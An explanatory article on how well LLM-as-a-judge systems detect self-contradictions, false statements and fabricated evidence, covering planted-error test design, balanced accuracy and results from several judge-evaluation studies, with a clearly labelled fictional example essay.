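# Do AI judges catch contradictions and made-up evidence in essays and debates?

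## What is a model judge, and how is its eye for errors tested?

A model judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) used to score, compare or criticise a text. Researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge". It appeals mostly because human markers are slow and expensive, while a model can give thousands of answers a mark and a written reason in an afternoon.

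Judging takes two main forms. In pointwise judging, the model receives one text and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, or a pass or fail. In pairwise judging, it receives two texts and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Many models favour a text because of its position, so careful experimenters run each pair twice with the order swapped. Either form may include a rubric (written criteria the judge has to apply) and a reference answer (a known good answer for comparison). An essay on school hours, unlike a maths problem, has no obvious reference answer.

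*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI developers using model judges to evaluate systems on benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing AI systems), to provide rewards when training a model, and to pick the best of several drafts. Outside AI development, people have tried them on student essays, debates and professional exams. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI systems took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and another model marked their answers. The marker occasionally gave nearly passing marks to answers with fatal flaws. Missed errors do more harm in training, where the judge rewards a model for making them many thousands of times, than in marking a single essay, where they make one mark unfair.

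### Three flaws in one essay

The short essay below is an illustration. The school in it, the study and the study's authors do not exist.

> Schools should start at nine. When Northfield High moved its first bell from 7.30 to 9.00, attendance rose in every year group. Teenagers need the change because the body clock shifts earlier at puberty, so they wake before dawn and are tired by noon. A 2019 study by Harmon and Ellery in the *Journal of Adolescent Sleep Policy* found that a later start raised grades by 18 per cent. Critics complain about the cost of buses, but money is not everything. Better-rested classes justified the fall in attendance among Northfield's oldest pupils.

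The essay contradicts itself on attendance, which cannot have risen in every year group if it fell among the oldest pupils. A judge can catch this contradiction from the text alone, but it has to connect the essay's second sentence with its last.

The sentence about the body clock is factually wrong. The clock shifts later at puberty, which is why teenagers find it hard to fall asleep early. Nothing else in the essay reveals the mistake, so a language model can recognize it only if it learned enough about the subject in training.

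Harmon and Ellery's study is fabricated evidence, which a judge can't confirm through close reading or general knowledge. The judge may not recognize the study, but the same is true of many real ones, so a person or a search tool has to look it up. Fabricated evidence also includes a real study that doesn't support the essay's claim. This takes longer to catch because the checker has to open the source and read it. A judge without a search tool could be very good at catching contradictions but very bad at catching invented references, and a single "error detection" score would hide the difference.

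A judge may detect a flaw without mentioning it or lowering the mark. When asked whether the essay contradicts itself on attendance, it may answer yes. When asked for comments on the essay, it may praise the structure and never mention the contradiction. When asked for a mark out of ten, it may mention the contradiction and still award the 8 that a sound essay would have earned. Success at noticing a flaw when asked, mentioning it unprompted or marking it down does not guarantee success at the other two. Most of the experiments below measure marking down, since the mark determines who passes or which model gets the reward.

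### The planted-error test

Experimenters test a judge by planting errors in essays themselves. When they use real essays with real errors, nobody knows in advance where all the errors are, so a judge that finds nothing may be right.

They start with a text that is sound, or at least free of the flaw being tested. For the school essay, that would be a version in which attendance rises throughout. They then introduce one known flaw with as small a change as possible, here by adding the remark about the oldest pupils. They also make a copy with a neutral edit, which changes the wording or layout but leaves the content as sound as before, such as replacing "first bell" with "start of lessons" or splitting one paragraph into two. The judge scores each version separately under the same instructions. If it detects the flaw and responds to nothing else, it will score the flawed copy below the original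 and the neutral copy the same as the original. In a pairwise test, the judge compares the original with the flawed copy and should choose the original.

The test needs neutral edits as well as damaging ones, because a judge that marked down every altered text would look perfect if all the alterations were flaws. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses both kinds of edit to test AI reviewers of scientific papers. The test suite in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes paraphrases and changes to layout and length, none of which should change the verdict.

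A language model can give the same text different marks on different runs, so a test also needs to measure how often verdicts change without an edit. Only changes above that rate can be attributed to the edit. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, a tool for auditing judges, had each judge mark the unedited items several times. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored chatbot conversations, 4 to 5% of its verdicts changed on a repeat and about 12% changed after a neutral edit.

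### Recall, false alarms and balanced accuracy

Recall is the share of real flaws that the judge finds. The false-positive rate is the share of sound texts, or sound sentences, that it wrongly flags. Each is trivial to perfect in isolation: flag everything and recall is 100%, flag nothing and the false-positive rate is zero. Balanced accuracy puts them together:

balanced accuracy = (recall + (1 − false-positive rate)) / 2

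A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

A judge that flags 90 of 100 flawed texts may still be poor at telling them from sound ones. If it also flags 70 of 100 sound texts, it is right about only 30 of them, and its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a judge affects a comparison between two AI systems. If a share *x* of a system's texts contain the flaw, the judge flags a share equal to recall × *x* + false-positive rate × (1 − *x*). Suppose 30% of one system's essays contain fabricated references and 10% of another's do. The judge above would flag 76% of the first system's essays and 72% of the second's. The true gap is 20 points but the measured gap is only 4, because the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's recall and its false-positive rate,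 here 0.2.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when flaws are rare. If 5 essays in 100 cite an invented source, a judge that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Collot and colleagues give a less extreme example with 1,000 items, 83 of which violate a policy. Judge A misses 20 of the 83 and Judge B misses 36, yet B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because it raises fewer false alarms among the other 917. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rate of missed violations and the rate of false alarms, but that weighting is a choice, and a school that might accuse a pupil of inventing sources because of a flag could reasonably prefer B.

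In practice, too, a judge can flag most errors without being able to tell faulty work from sound work. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026), judges read records of AI agents at work and decided whether a given step was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 of 30 faulty steps, but also 23 of 30 comparison steps. If the comparison steps count as sound, its balanced accuracy was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 flagged too few steps, catching only 2 of the 30 faulty ones and flagging none of the comparison ones. Much of this apparent poor judgement came from gaps in the records, which lacked some of the agents' tool calls (requests to outside programs). Once the experimenters restored them, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 faulty steps and 7 comparison steps, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72, and Claude Opus 5 flagged 20 faulty steps and 2 comparison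 steps.

### Why agreement with human marks is weak evidence

People who build judges usually justify them in another way, by showing that their marks agree with those of human markers. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the judge catches errors. A teacher and a model could give matching marks to a hundred essays while both missing the five that cite invented studies. The model would then agree perfectly with the teacher even though its recall on the invented studies was zero.

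Feng and colleagues point out that human raters overlook subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. They cite agreement among raters of only 66% and 63% on two widely used datasets.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends heavily on which humans are asked. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly old open model, on 1,600 summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For "consistency", which measures whether a summary stays true to its article, the experts' average had a correlation of 0.006 with the crowdworkers'. Both panels were reliable in the usual statistical sense, as their members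 broadly agreed among themselves. Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right, and the study covers only one dataset.

A judge can agree with verdicts known to be correct and still be poor at detecting errors. Hassell and colleagues had judges decide whether worked solutions to school maths problems were right. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the correct verdict on 96 to 97% of the original items. Another AI model then damaged solutions that the judge had passed, and GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict in only 41% or 55% of cases, depending on which model did the damage. A separate AI system checked that the damage was real, but it could have been wrong, so some of the edited solutions may not have deserved a fail, though it would take many such cases to explain the difference.

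### The study that set the pattern

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) ran the planted-error test on a large scale and across several ways of judging in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. The judges they tested are long out of date, so the results are only of historical interest, but the design is still the best example of how the method works.

The researchers began with 500 prompts that called for long-form writing, factual answers, following detailed instructions, or reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, answered the prompts, and the researchers checked a quarter of the answers by hand. The same model then inserted flaws into the answers, with separate instructions for each of 22 categories of flaw. It swapped names (Poland became London), altered numbers (1987 became 1887), negated facts, changed a formula from πr² to 2πr, and introduced spelling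 mistakes.

Seventeen graduate students then compared the damaged answers with the originals and decided whether each change deserved a lower mark. Some did not, because GPT-4-Turbo had sometimes strayed from its instructions or described a change it never made. The finished set holds 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 carry a flaw from one of the 22 categories and 516 are neutral edits. The neutral edits include changes the students decided did not deserve a lower mark and paraphrases by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

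In pointwise judging, a flaw counted as missed if it did not change the score. In pairwise judging, it counted as missed if the judge saw the pair in both orders and did not pick the original. When the judge had a reference answer, a flaw counted as missed if the flawed answer got full marks. The table shows the share of flaws that GPT-4-Turbo missed, and the last column shows the share of neutral edits that it correctly did not penalize.

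| Judging mode | Long-form writing | Factual answers | Instructions | Reasoning | Neutral edits left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, with an explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Pointwise, with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Pairwise, with a named criterion and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Pointwise, with a reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

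Doddapaneni and colleagues concluded that judges missed more than half of the quality drops on average, even with the best models and prompts. Judges sometimes identified an error in their written explanation without lowering the score. Of the judges tested without a reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo performed best. On factual answers, with the same pointwise prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of the flaws and Claude 3 Opus missed 84%.

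The rubric seems to have made the judge much worse, but it also nearly eliminated false alarms, as the last column shows. For factual errors, balanced accuracy is roughly 0.6 with or without the rubric. This figure is rough because the neutral edits span all four abilities. The rubric prompts also used a scale of only 1 to 3, on which one wrong date will seldom lower the score by a whole point. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

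The reference answer clearly helped, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.76 on factual errors, but the test was generous. The reference was the original answer that the flawed copy came from, and any mark short of perfect counted as a catch, so a harsh judge could catch most flaws while also marking down sound answers. Meta's Llama-3-70B missed just 1% of factual flaws in this mode but gave full marks to only 13% of the neutral edits, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.56.

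Results varied widely by category. With the plain pointwise prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 10% of breaks in coherence, 23% of arithmetic slips, 46% of negated facts, 51% of wrong names, 59% of wrong numbers, 75% of faults in chronology and 80% of spelling mistakes. In the pairwise mode shown in the table, it preferred the answer that rested on a wrong assumption about the task in 65 of 81 cases. "Consistency" in this study means an even tone and terminology, and none of the 22 categories is designed to plant a contradiction between two statements.

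### Judges of 2026

The closest successors to that study use new material, so their figures can't be compared item by item with the 2024 ones. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in the work of "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports with sources. They made 200 flawed reports and 272 flawed records of the agents' reasoning and tool use. An AI editor rewrote one passage or step at a time, and two trained annotators checked that each flaw was present in the edited version and absent from the original.

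A judge succeeded only if it scored the original strictly higher than the flawed copy. When judges used a rubric to score each version of a report on its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 47.5% of the pairs, GPT-5.4 on 38%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 35% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 32.5%. Ties count as failures, so a figure under 50% mostly means that the flaw made too little difference to change the score, not that the judge did worse than guessing. The benchmark includes no neutral edits, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. When the judges scored the reports in pieces, GPT-5.4 rose to 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 57%.

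Hassell and colleagues got somewhat better results on shorter texts. When they damaged chatbot answers from a standard benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna lowered the score in 63 to 65% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 65 to 69%, and the small Gemma 3 4B in 47 to 53%. Newer judges are probably better at this than those of 2024, but the test items differed, so the size of the gain is a guess. On long reports with sources, which are closer to an essay with references, models from the first half of 2026 still missed most planted flaws when they scored the whole text at once.

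### When the test set is at fault

These tests depend on the planted flaws being what the experimenter thinks they are. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case where they were not. Judges saw a true and a false answer about a passage, in English and in Turkish, and had to pick the one faithful to the passage. An AI model wrote the false Turkish answers. One judge, GLM-5.2, chose correctly 96% of the time in English and 64% in Turkish.

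GLM's weakness in judging Turkish answers seemed to come from how it responded to one particular model's writing. The weakness appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500, so the 32-point gap looked reliable, and Ballı identified GLM's limited exposure to languages other than Chinese and English as a plausible cause. But when a different model wrote the false answers in a controlled experiment, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%.

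The result was false because Ballı's program limited both the judges' one-letter verdicts and the false answers from the first writer, DeepSeek, to five tokens, or word fragments. When Ballı finally read the Turkish items, 81% began with filler such as "Of course" and broke off after a few words. Another 12% repeated the true answer word for word, so the judge had no right choice to make. With a longer limit, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's items too. A bigger sample, a replication, a causal explanation and a controlled comparison had each made the false result more convincing.

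Software engineers call it a "test oracle problem" when they have no easy automatic way to tell whether an output is correct. Ballı argues that test sets with model-written flaws have this problem, because a program cannot tell a broken item from one that is merely short. If a fixed rule turns the sound text into the flawed one, a program can compare the two and catch any item where nothing changed. Ballı tested this on 50 sentences whose numbers were supposed to be altered, deliberately leaving 20 unchanged. The comparison found all 20.

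Some recent test sets edit texts by fixed rules. The edits in *BabelJudge* (2026) change digits, delete names, shuffle or drop sentences, and pad a text with repetitions. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes inserting near-miss numbers into mathematical solutions without a language model, for example by shifting a value by one or two or transposing two digits. Such rules cannot compose a subtle contradiction, and they can leave signs of editing. One edit in the mathematical set cuts the last quarter of the reasoning and reattaches the final answer, and a judge might reject the text only because of the visible break. A string comparison proves only that the text changed, so a person still has to judge whether the change made it worse.

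When a model writes the flaws, the detection rate also depends on which model wrote them. When Hassell and colleagues swapped one flaw-writing model for another, detection rates changed by 7.5 percentage points on average, while the response to neutral edits changed by half a point. On the maths problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 49% of the flaws written by one model and 68% of those written by the other. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test set produced it.

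For model-written sets, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from every condition before computing anything, and reporting how long the items are and how many are broken. If 30% of the items are faulty, the chance that 13 random ones all look fine is 0.7 to the power of 13, or about 1%. If 10% are faulty, the same confidence takes 44 items. A quick read will therefore expose a collapse like the Turkish one, but finding scattered weak or misdirected edits requires the kind of slower vetting that the seventeen students did in 2024.

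## Can a judge tell when a text contradicts itself?

Of the three flaws in the school essay, the contradiction about attendance should be the easiest to catch, since all the evidence is in the essay itself (though checking an essay against itself can't reveal an error that it repeats consistently). But the essay's last sentence mentions the fall in attendance only in passing, as an acceptable tradeoff for better-rested classes, and a reader following the argument about sleep could easily miss it.

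Many contradictions can also be recognized only by inference. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of workplace policies, found five real contradictions, including one in the University of South Florida's staff regulations. One rule says employees must be in "pay status", meaning on the payroll, to receive a pay increase of any kind. Another says employees who return from unpaid leave receive the mandatory increases they missed. To see the conflict, a reader must infer that people on unpaid leave are not in pay status. Even then, a lawyer could argue that they are back on the payroll by the time the increase arrives.

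Checking every pair of claims for contradictions also takes many comparisons. An essay that makes 40 claims contains 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. Suppose that one pair is a real contradiction, and that the judge catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. That makes about eight false alarms, so the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) is only about 11%. To raise just one false alarm per real contradiction, it could wrongly flag no more than one of the other 779 pairs. An essay with 80 claims has 3,160 pairs and would produce about 32 false alarms at the same 1% rate. A judge can instead read the whole essay at once, but then it may never compare the two sentences that conflict.

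### Asking the judge directly

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) was the first broad test of whether models can tell when a text contradicts itself. The models it tested are obsolete, but researchers still use its documents. The set contains 449 news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories with one planted contradiction each, and 442 documents without one. The longest documents have perhaps 1,700 words. GPT-4 wrote the contradicting statements, a program inserted them wherever they read smoothly, and two people checked each result.

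Li and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 in several ways, and its success depended heavily on which one they used.

| What GPT-4 had to do | Success on documents with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Say whether the document contradicts itself | Said yes to 8% |
| Say whether it does, and quote the evidence | Said yes to 39%, with the right sentence for 36% |
| Pick the five likeliest sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | Included the right sentence in 70% |
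| Find the sentence that contradicts a given one | Found it in 77% |

With the bare yes-or-no question, GPT-4 almost never flagged a document, whether or not it contained a contradiction, and its balanced accuracy was about 0.54. Requiring it to quote evidence raised that to roughly 0.67. The last two tasks are easier because the model is told there is a contradiction, so it can't raise a false alarm on a clean document. Even so, five sentences picked at random would include the right one only 16% of the time. GPT-4 could evidently recognize most of these contradictions when told to look for them, and much of its failure on the first question came from a bias toward answering no.

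When it had to pick five sentences, GPT-4 found 88% of contradictions between numbers and 85% of plain negations, but only 61% of contradictions between opinions and 50% of those between emotions, such as a rescue team that searches "worriedly" in one place and "happily" in another. Unexpectedly, it did better when the two halves of a contradiction were further apart, finding 89% of those more than four sentences apart, 63% of the closer ones and 51% of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the types of contradiction being spread unevenly over the distances. In documents this short, the subject of the two statements seems to matter more than the distance between them.

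GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had the opposite weakness. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it the same documents and asked it to judge whether each contradicted itself and to quote the evidence. It flagged 76% of the contradictory documents but also 40% of the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.68, barely above GPT-4's. It quoted the planted sentence in only 54% of the contradictory documents. In more than a fifth of them, it gave the right verdict but quoted something else, which would be little use to a pupil who wanted to know what to fix.

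Tan and colleagues tried to improve the quotations by deleting the sentences GPT-4o had quoted, asking again until it found nothing more, and then having it trim the combined list. This took about four extra calls per document and raised the share of contradictory documents in which it quoted the right sentence from 54% to 57%. It didn't reduce false alarms, because the first verdict was kept. A simpler step, having GPT-4o review its own answer and revise it unless it was very confident, improved the verdicts. GPT-4o then flagged 14% of the clean documents instead of 40%, and although recall fell to 67%, balanced accuracy rose to 0.76. However, it quoted the right sentence in only 49% of the contradictory documents.

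The newest figure, from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), is not much higher. The study combined Li and colleagues' documents with step-by-step solutions that contain contradictions, 1,646 items in all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, its lowest on any of the study's five kinds of error. The study also tested five "decision models", cheap systems that return a verdict and a probability but no text. The best reached 0.73, and the others scored between 0.58 and 0.69. One of the five, jev, missed 49% of the contradictions in Li and colleagues' documents.

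That 0.77 probably understates what GPT-6 Sol can do, because Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict with no explanation and the replies took about two seconds on average, which leaves little time for reasoning. On the other hand, the documents have been public since 2023, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

Some of the "false alarms" in these tests may also be real contradictions that nobody planted. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, experts inserted inconsistencies into long technical documents from their own fields, and GPT-5 found 64% of them. It also flagged passages that the experts had not changed. The researchers reviewed its 196 suggestions for 50 research preprints and judged 136 to be genuine inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. News articles and stories probably contain some too, so when a judge finds one in a supposedly clean document,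 the test counts a correct answer as a mistake.

### Comparing sentences in pairs

The alternative is to split the text into sentences and check them in pairs. Developers often do this with an entailment model, a small model that classifies one passage as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards another. It is fast enough to run on thousands of pairs, but its only input is the two passages.

Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025), in *LegalWiz*, compared an entailment model with GPT-4o on legal documents containing planted contradictions. A language model had written the documents for a fictional aerospace company. To avoid checking every pair of sentences, their program kept only the five most similar candidates for each sentence. They also built a hybrid that combines the two models' verdicts and uses the more confident one when they disagree. The table gives the results for 100 pairs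 of sentences, where both sentences in each pair come from the same document. The percentages imply that 38 of the pairs were real contradictions, and the counts are calculated from that number.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Contradictions found (of 38) | False alarms (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 81.6% | 37.3% | 31 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3% | 74.4% | 29 | 10 |
| Hybrid | 89.5% | 89.5% | 34 | 4 |

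The entailment model flagged 83 of the 100 pairs, so its high recall means very little. GPT-4o found almost as many contradictions with a fifth as many false alarms. The hybrid beat both, apparently because each model was confident about some contradictions that the other missed.

These figures overstate how well all three detectors perform. Mantravadi and colleagues built the test set from pairs that at least one detector had flagged, then added the planted contradictions, so it leaves out any unplanted contradiction that all three missed. The set has only 38 contradictions, and the hybrid caught just five more of them than GPT-4o. When the two sentences came from different documents, the hybrid's precision fell to 66.1% and its recall to 76.5%.

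In a much larger test, As Sami and colleagues planted 100 contradictions in a local government's staff policies, whose 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. They gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick one whole document at a time and asked for all its contradictions. The models found more than 90% of those planted within a single document. But even when reading the whole document at once, they raised seven or eight false alarms for every real contradiction, a precision below 14%.

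The researchers' own system first uses a search program to pick out about 31,000 pairs of clauses that are likely to conflict. GPT-5 mini cuts these to 490, and a stronger model checks each remaining pair. When GPT-5.1 did the final check and was given only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When it was also given the five clauses on either side of each one, it confirmed 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Neither search tools nor debates between several models improved on this single reading.

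The surrounding text helps because a policy often states a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Read alone, the rule seems to contradict another clause, but the exception removes the conflict. Essays probably have a similar problem. A pupil may write "Critics say that attendance fell" and then argue that the critics are wrong. A detector given only that sentence could easily flag it as a contradiction.

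The system may do worse in use than it did in this test, because Sami and colleagues wrote the planted contradictions themselves and did not count a false alarm if one of the two clauses closely matched a planted one. The final check caught 82 to 94% of contradictions within a document, depending on the model, but only 55 to 59% of those between two documents. The within-document range is the relevant one for a single essay.

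### When the judge is only asked for a review

In all these experiments, the judge is told to look for contradictions. A judge that marks an essay usually gets a more general instruction and has to decide for itself whether to check that the conclusions fit the evidence. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, by Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych, is the most careful test of judges in that situation.

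The researchers took 133 papers from leading AI conferences and used GPT-4o-mini to trace how each paper's main finding rests on its conclusions, and the conclusions on its results. The model then broke one of these links and changed the text to match. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped a condition that limited the finding. Others added a result that the experiments never produced, such as "an even greater improvement of 7%". A third kind changed the results that supported a conclusion, for instance by lowering a table score from 0.907 to 0.807. This produced 391 damaged papers. Another 540 copies had neutral edits, which switched between active and passive sentences or British and American spelling, added small language mistakes, or moved tables and captions.

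A reader can find the fault in each damaged paper by comparing one part of the paper with another. Not all of these faults are strict contradictions. A paper that measures a correlation and then claims a cause has overreached, but both statements could be true.

Twelve automatic reviewers then assessed every version. Nine were general models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, given a short prompt or a conference's guidelines. Two had extra training on peer reviews, and one was a group of AI agents that divide up the work. For each review, Dycke and Gurevych counted the comments about the soundness of the research, measured the share of positive statements, and recorded the overall score. They compared these three measures with those from the same system's review of the original paper.

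None of the twelve showed a statistically significant difference between the damaged papers and the neutral copies on any of the three measures.

A result like this could also mean that the measures were too crude to detect a difference. To rule that out, Dycke and Gurevych built an "oracle", an artificial reviewer that was told where the faults were. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper and, for damaged papers, added a comment about the fault and lowered the score. All three measures detected the change. The oracle's average gap between damaging and neutral edits was 1.70 times the normal spread of reactions to neutral edits. The figure was 0.13 for Reviewer2, the most responsive real system, and 0.08 or less for the other eleven.

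The oracle's reactions were easier to detect than a real reviewer's, however, because its reviews were all paraphrases of one original. The real systems' reviews varied much more, even when the paper was essentially the same. Across the systems examined, reviews of the neutral copies shared only 27 to 57% of their points with the review of the original. That variation could hide an occasional mention of the fault. The measures also counted comments about soundness in general, so a review that replaced a vague complaint with the correct one would have shown no change. The experiment therefore rules out a strong reaction to broken logic, but the reviewers may still have caught the fault occasionally.

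The edits were imperfect too. Three researchers examined 92 of the damaged papers and judged that about 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about whether a particular edit did. Some edits only inserted the word "significant", which readers could take as a statistical claim or as emphasis. If a tenth of the edits were harmless, that would slightly weaken a real effect but could not hide a large one. The age of the models is a bigger reservation. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models might well do better with the same instructions.

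### When the judge is asked to find the error

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, also altered research papers, but they told the judge to find the errors. They took papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 identify each paper's central claims, then change the text so that one claim no longer held. The resulting set has 713 papers with one planted error each. Human checkers reviewed a sample of the errors and accepted 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's as valid.

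Five leading models from late 2025 received the damaged papers. Each could return up to ten passages, starting with the most serious error, and succeeded if any passage matched the planted error.

| Model | Right with its first passage | Right within three | Right within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
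| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 typically listed nine passages and Gemini 2.5 Pro only four, which accounts for part of the gap in the last column. Someone who used GPT-5 to check a paper would have to read about nine suspected errors for a 39% chance that the planted one was among them. Some of the other passages may have been real mistakes in the original papers. Every paper in the set has a planted error, so the set can't be used to measure a false-positive rate.

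The errors were also chosen to be unusually hard to find. Xi and colleagues asked the model that had written each error whether it was too easy to spot, then had the same model search the altered paper for it. They discarded every error that the model judged too easy or managed to find. Only about 5% of GPT-5's errors made it into the pool from which they drew the final set. Direct internal contradictions were one of the four main kinds of error removed. The table therefore shows how well models find subtle errors in long technical papers. They would probably catch a plain contradiction, like the one in the school essay, a good deal more often.

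The instructions may not explain the whole difference between Dycke and Gurevych's null result and the 39%. The second study used newer models and different errors, and pointing to the right passage once in ten tries is much easier than writing a noticeably harsher review. Experiments that change only the task give better evidence. GPT-4 flagged only 8% of Li and colleagues' contradictory documents, but it found the planted sentence in 70% of them when it was told that there was something to find. Xi and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Liu and Shah on 13 short papers with deliberate errors, in which models did poorly when asked to review a paper and better when asked to look for errors.

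The wording of the request to a model judge therefore matters. A teacher who asks only for a mark and comments is in the same position as Dycke and Gurevych's reviewers, and can't assume an essay is consistent just because the judge reports no problem. Asking separately for contradictions, with quotations, will find more of them, but it also produces false alarms, so somebody has to check the list.

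### Human readers miss contradictions too

People also do badly at this, even when they know what to look for. Li and colleagues gave 150 of their documents to human readers, one reader per document, and asked them to say whether the text contradicted itself and to quote the evidence. The readers correctly located the contradiction in 20 of the 75 contradictory documents (27%), compared with 26 for GPT-4. They also wrongly flagged 10 of the 75 clean documents, compared with 7 for GPT-4. Li and colleagues suggest that people lose track of details in a long text. The annotators who had checked the documents earlier had an easier task, because they saw the two conflicting statements highlighted.

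Mantravadi and colleagues had people rate their legal documents for fluency and coherence. The raters noticed the planted contradictions in only 43% of cases, and gave the documents an average of 4.5 out of 5 for coherence. Li and colleagues cite psychology experiments from the early 1990s in which readers struggled to spot contradictions in unfamiliar, informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart. People marking essays on a subject outside their own are in a fairly similar position.

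A model can help people find contradictions even if it is an unreliable judge. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trial in which eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent half an hour looking for inconsistencies in one article with an AI tool and half an hour on another article without it. The tool highlighted suspicious claims and linked to the conflicting evidence. The editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it, even though they could use search engines and chatbots in the other session. The trial was small, and comparing an article with the rest of Wikipedia is a larger search than checking an essay against itself. The editors also had the time and expertise to reject the tool's mistakes, whereas nobody corrects a judge that marks essays unattended.

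## Can a judge spot a false statement without the source in front of it?

A judge can find a contradiction by reading the essay alone, but it often needs outside knowledge to spot a false statement. A judge that sees only the school essay must rely on its memory to catch the mistake about the body clock. Here that is probably enough, since it is textbook knowledge that the body clock shifts later at puberty. If Northfield High were a real school, its attendance would be much harder to check, because hardly any model would have seen the records.

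Suppose pupils at two schools write the same sentence, "Attendance rose after the change", which is true at one school and false at the other. A judge that sees only the sentence gets identical input both times, so it can't treat the two cases differently. If it flags the sentence with probability *p*, its recall is *p* and its false-positive rate is also *p*:

balanced accuracy = (*p* + (1 − *p*)) / 2 = 0.5

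A suspicious judge has a higher *p* than a trusting one, but neither does better than a coin toss. A smarter judge doesn't either, because it still lacks the information that distinguishes the two schools.

This argument applies only when neither the text nor the judge's memory offers a clue to whether a claim is true. Real errors often leave such a clue, such as an implausibly large figure. It takes experiments to find out how much these clues help a judge.

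### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judge the same texts and instructions twice, once with the material the texts had to agree with and once without it. The texts came from seven public datasets, including news summaries, translations, and answers that AI systems wrote from retrieved passages.

In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. The reply would have been correct if the passages had given no cost information, and a judge can't check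 that from the reply alone.

In the clearest overall result, three judges did much better with the source than without it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Flash but scored only 0.012 higher without the document. With the document, Flash did as well as either of the others. Opus without the source also scored below Flash with it on answers written from retrieved passages, where their scores on F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, were 0.217 and 0.336.

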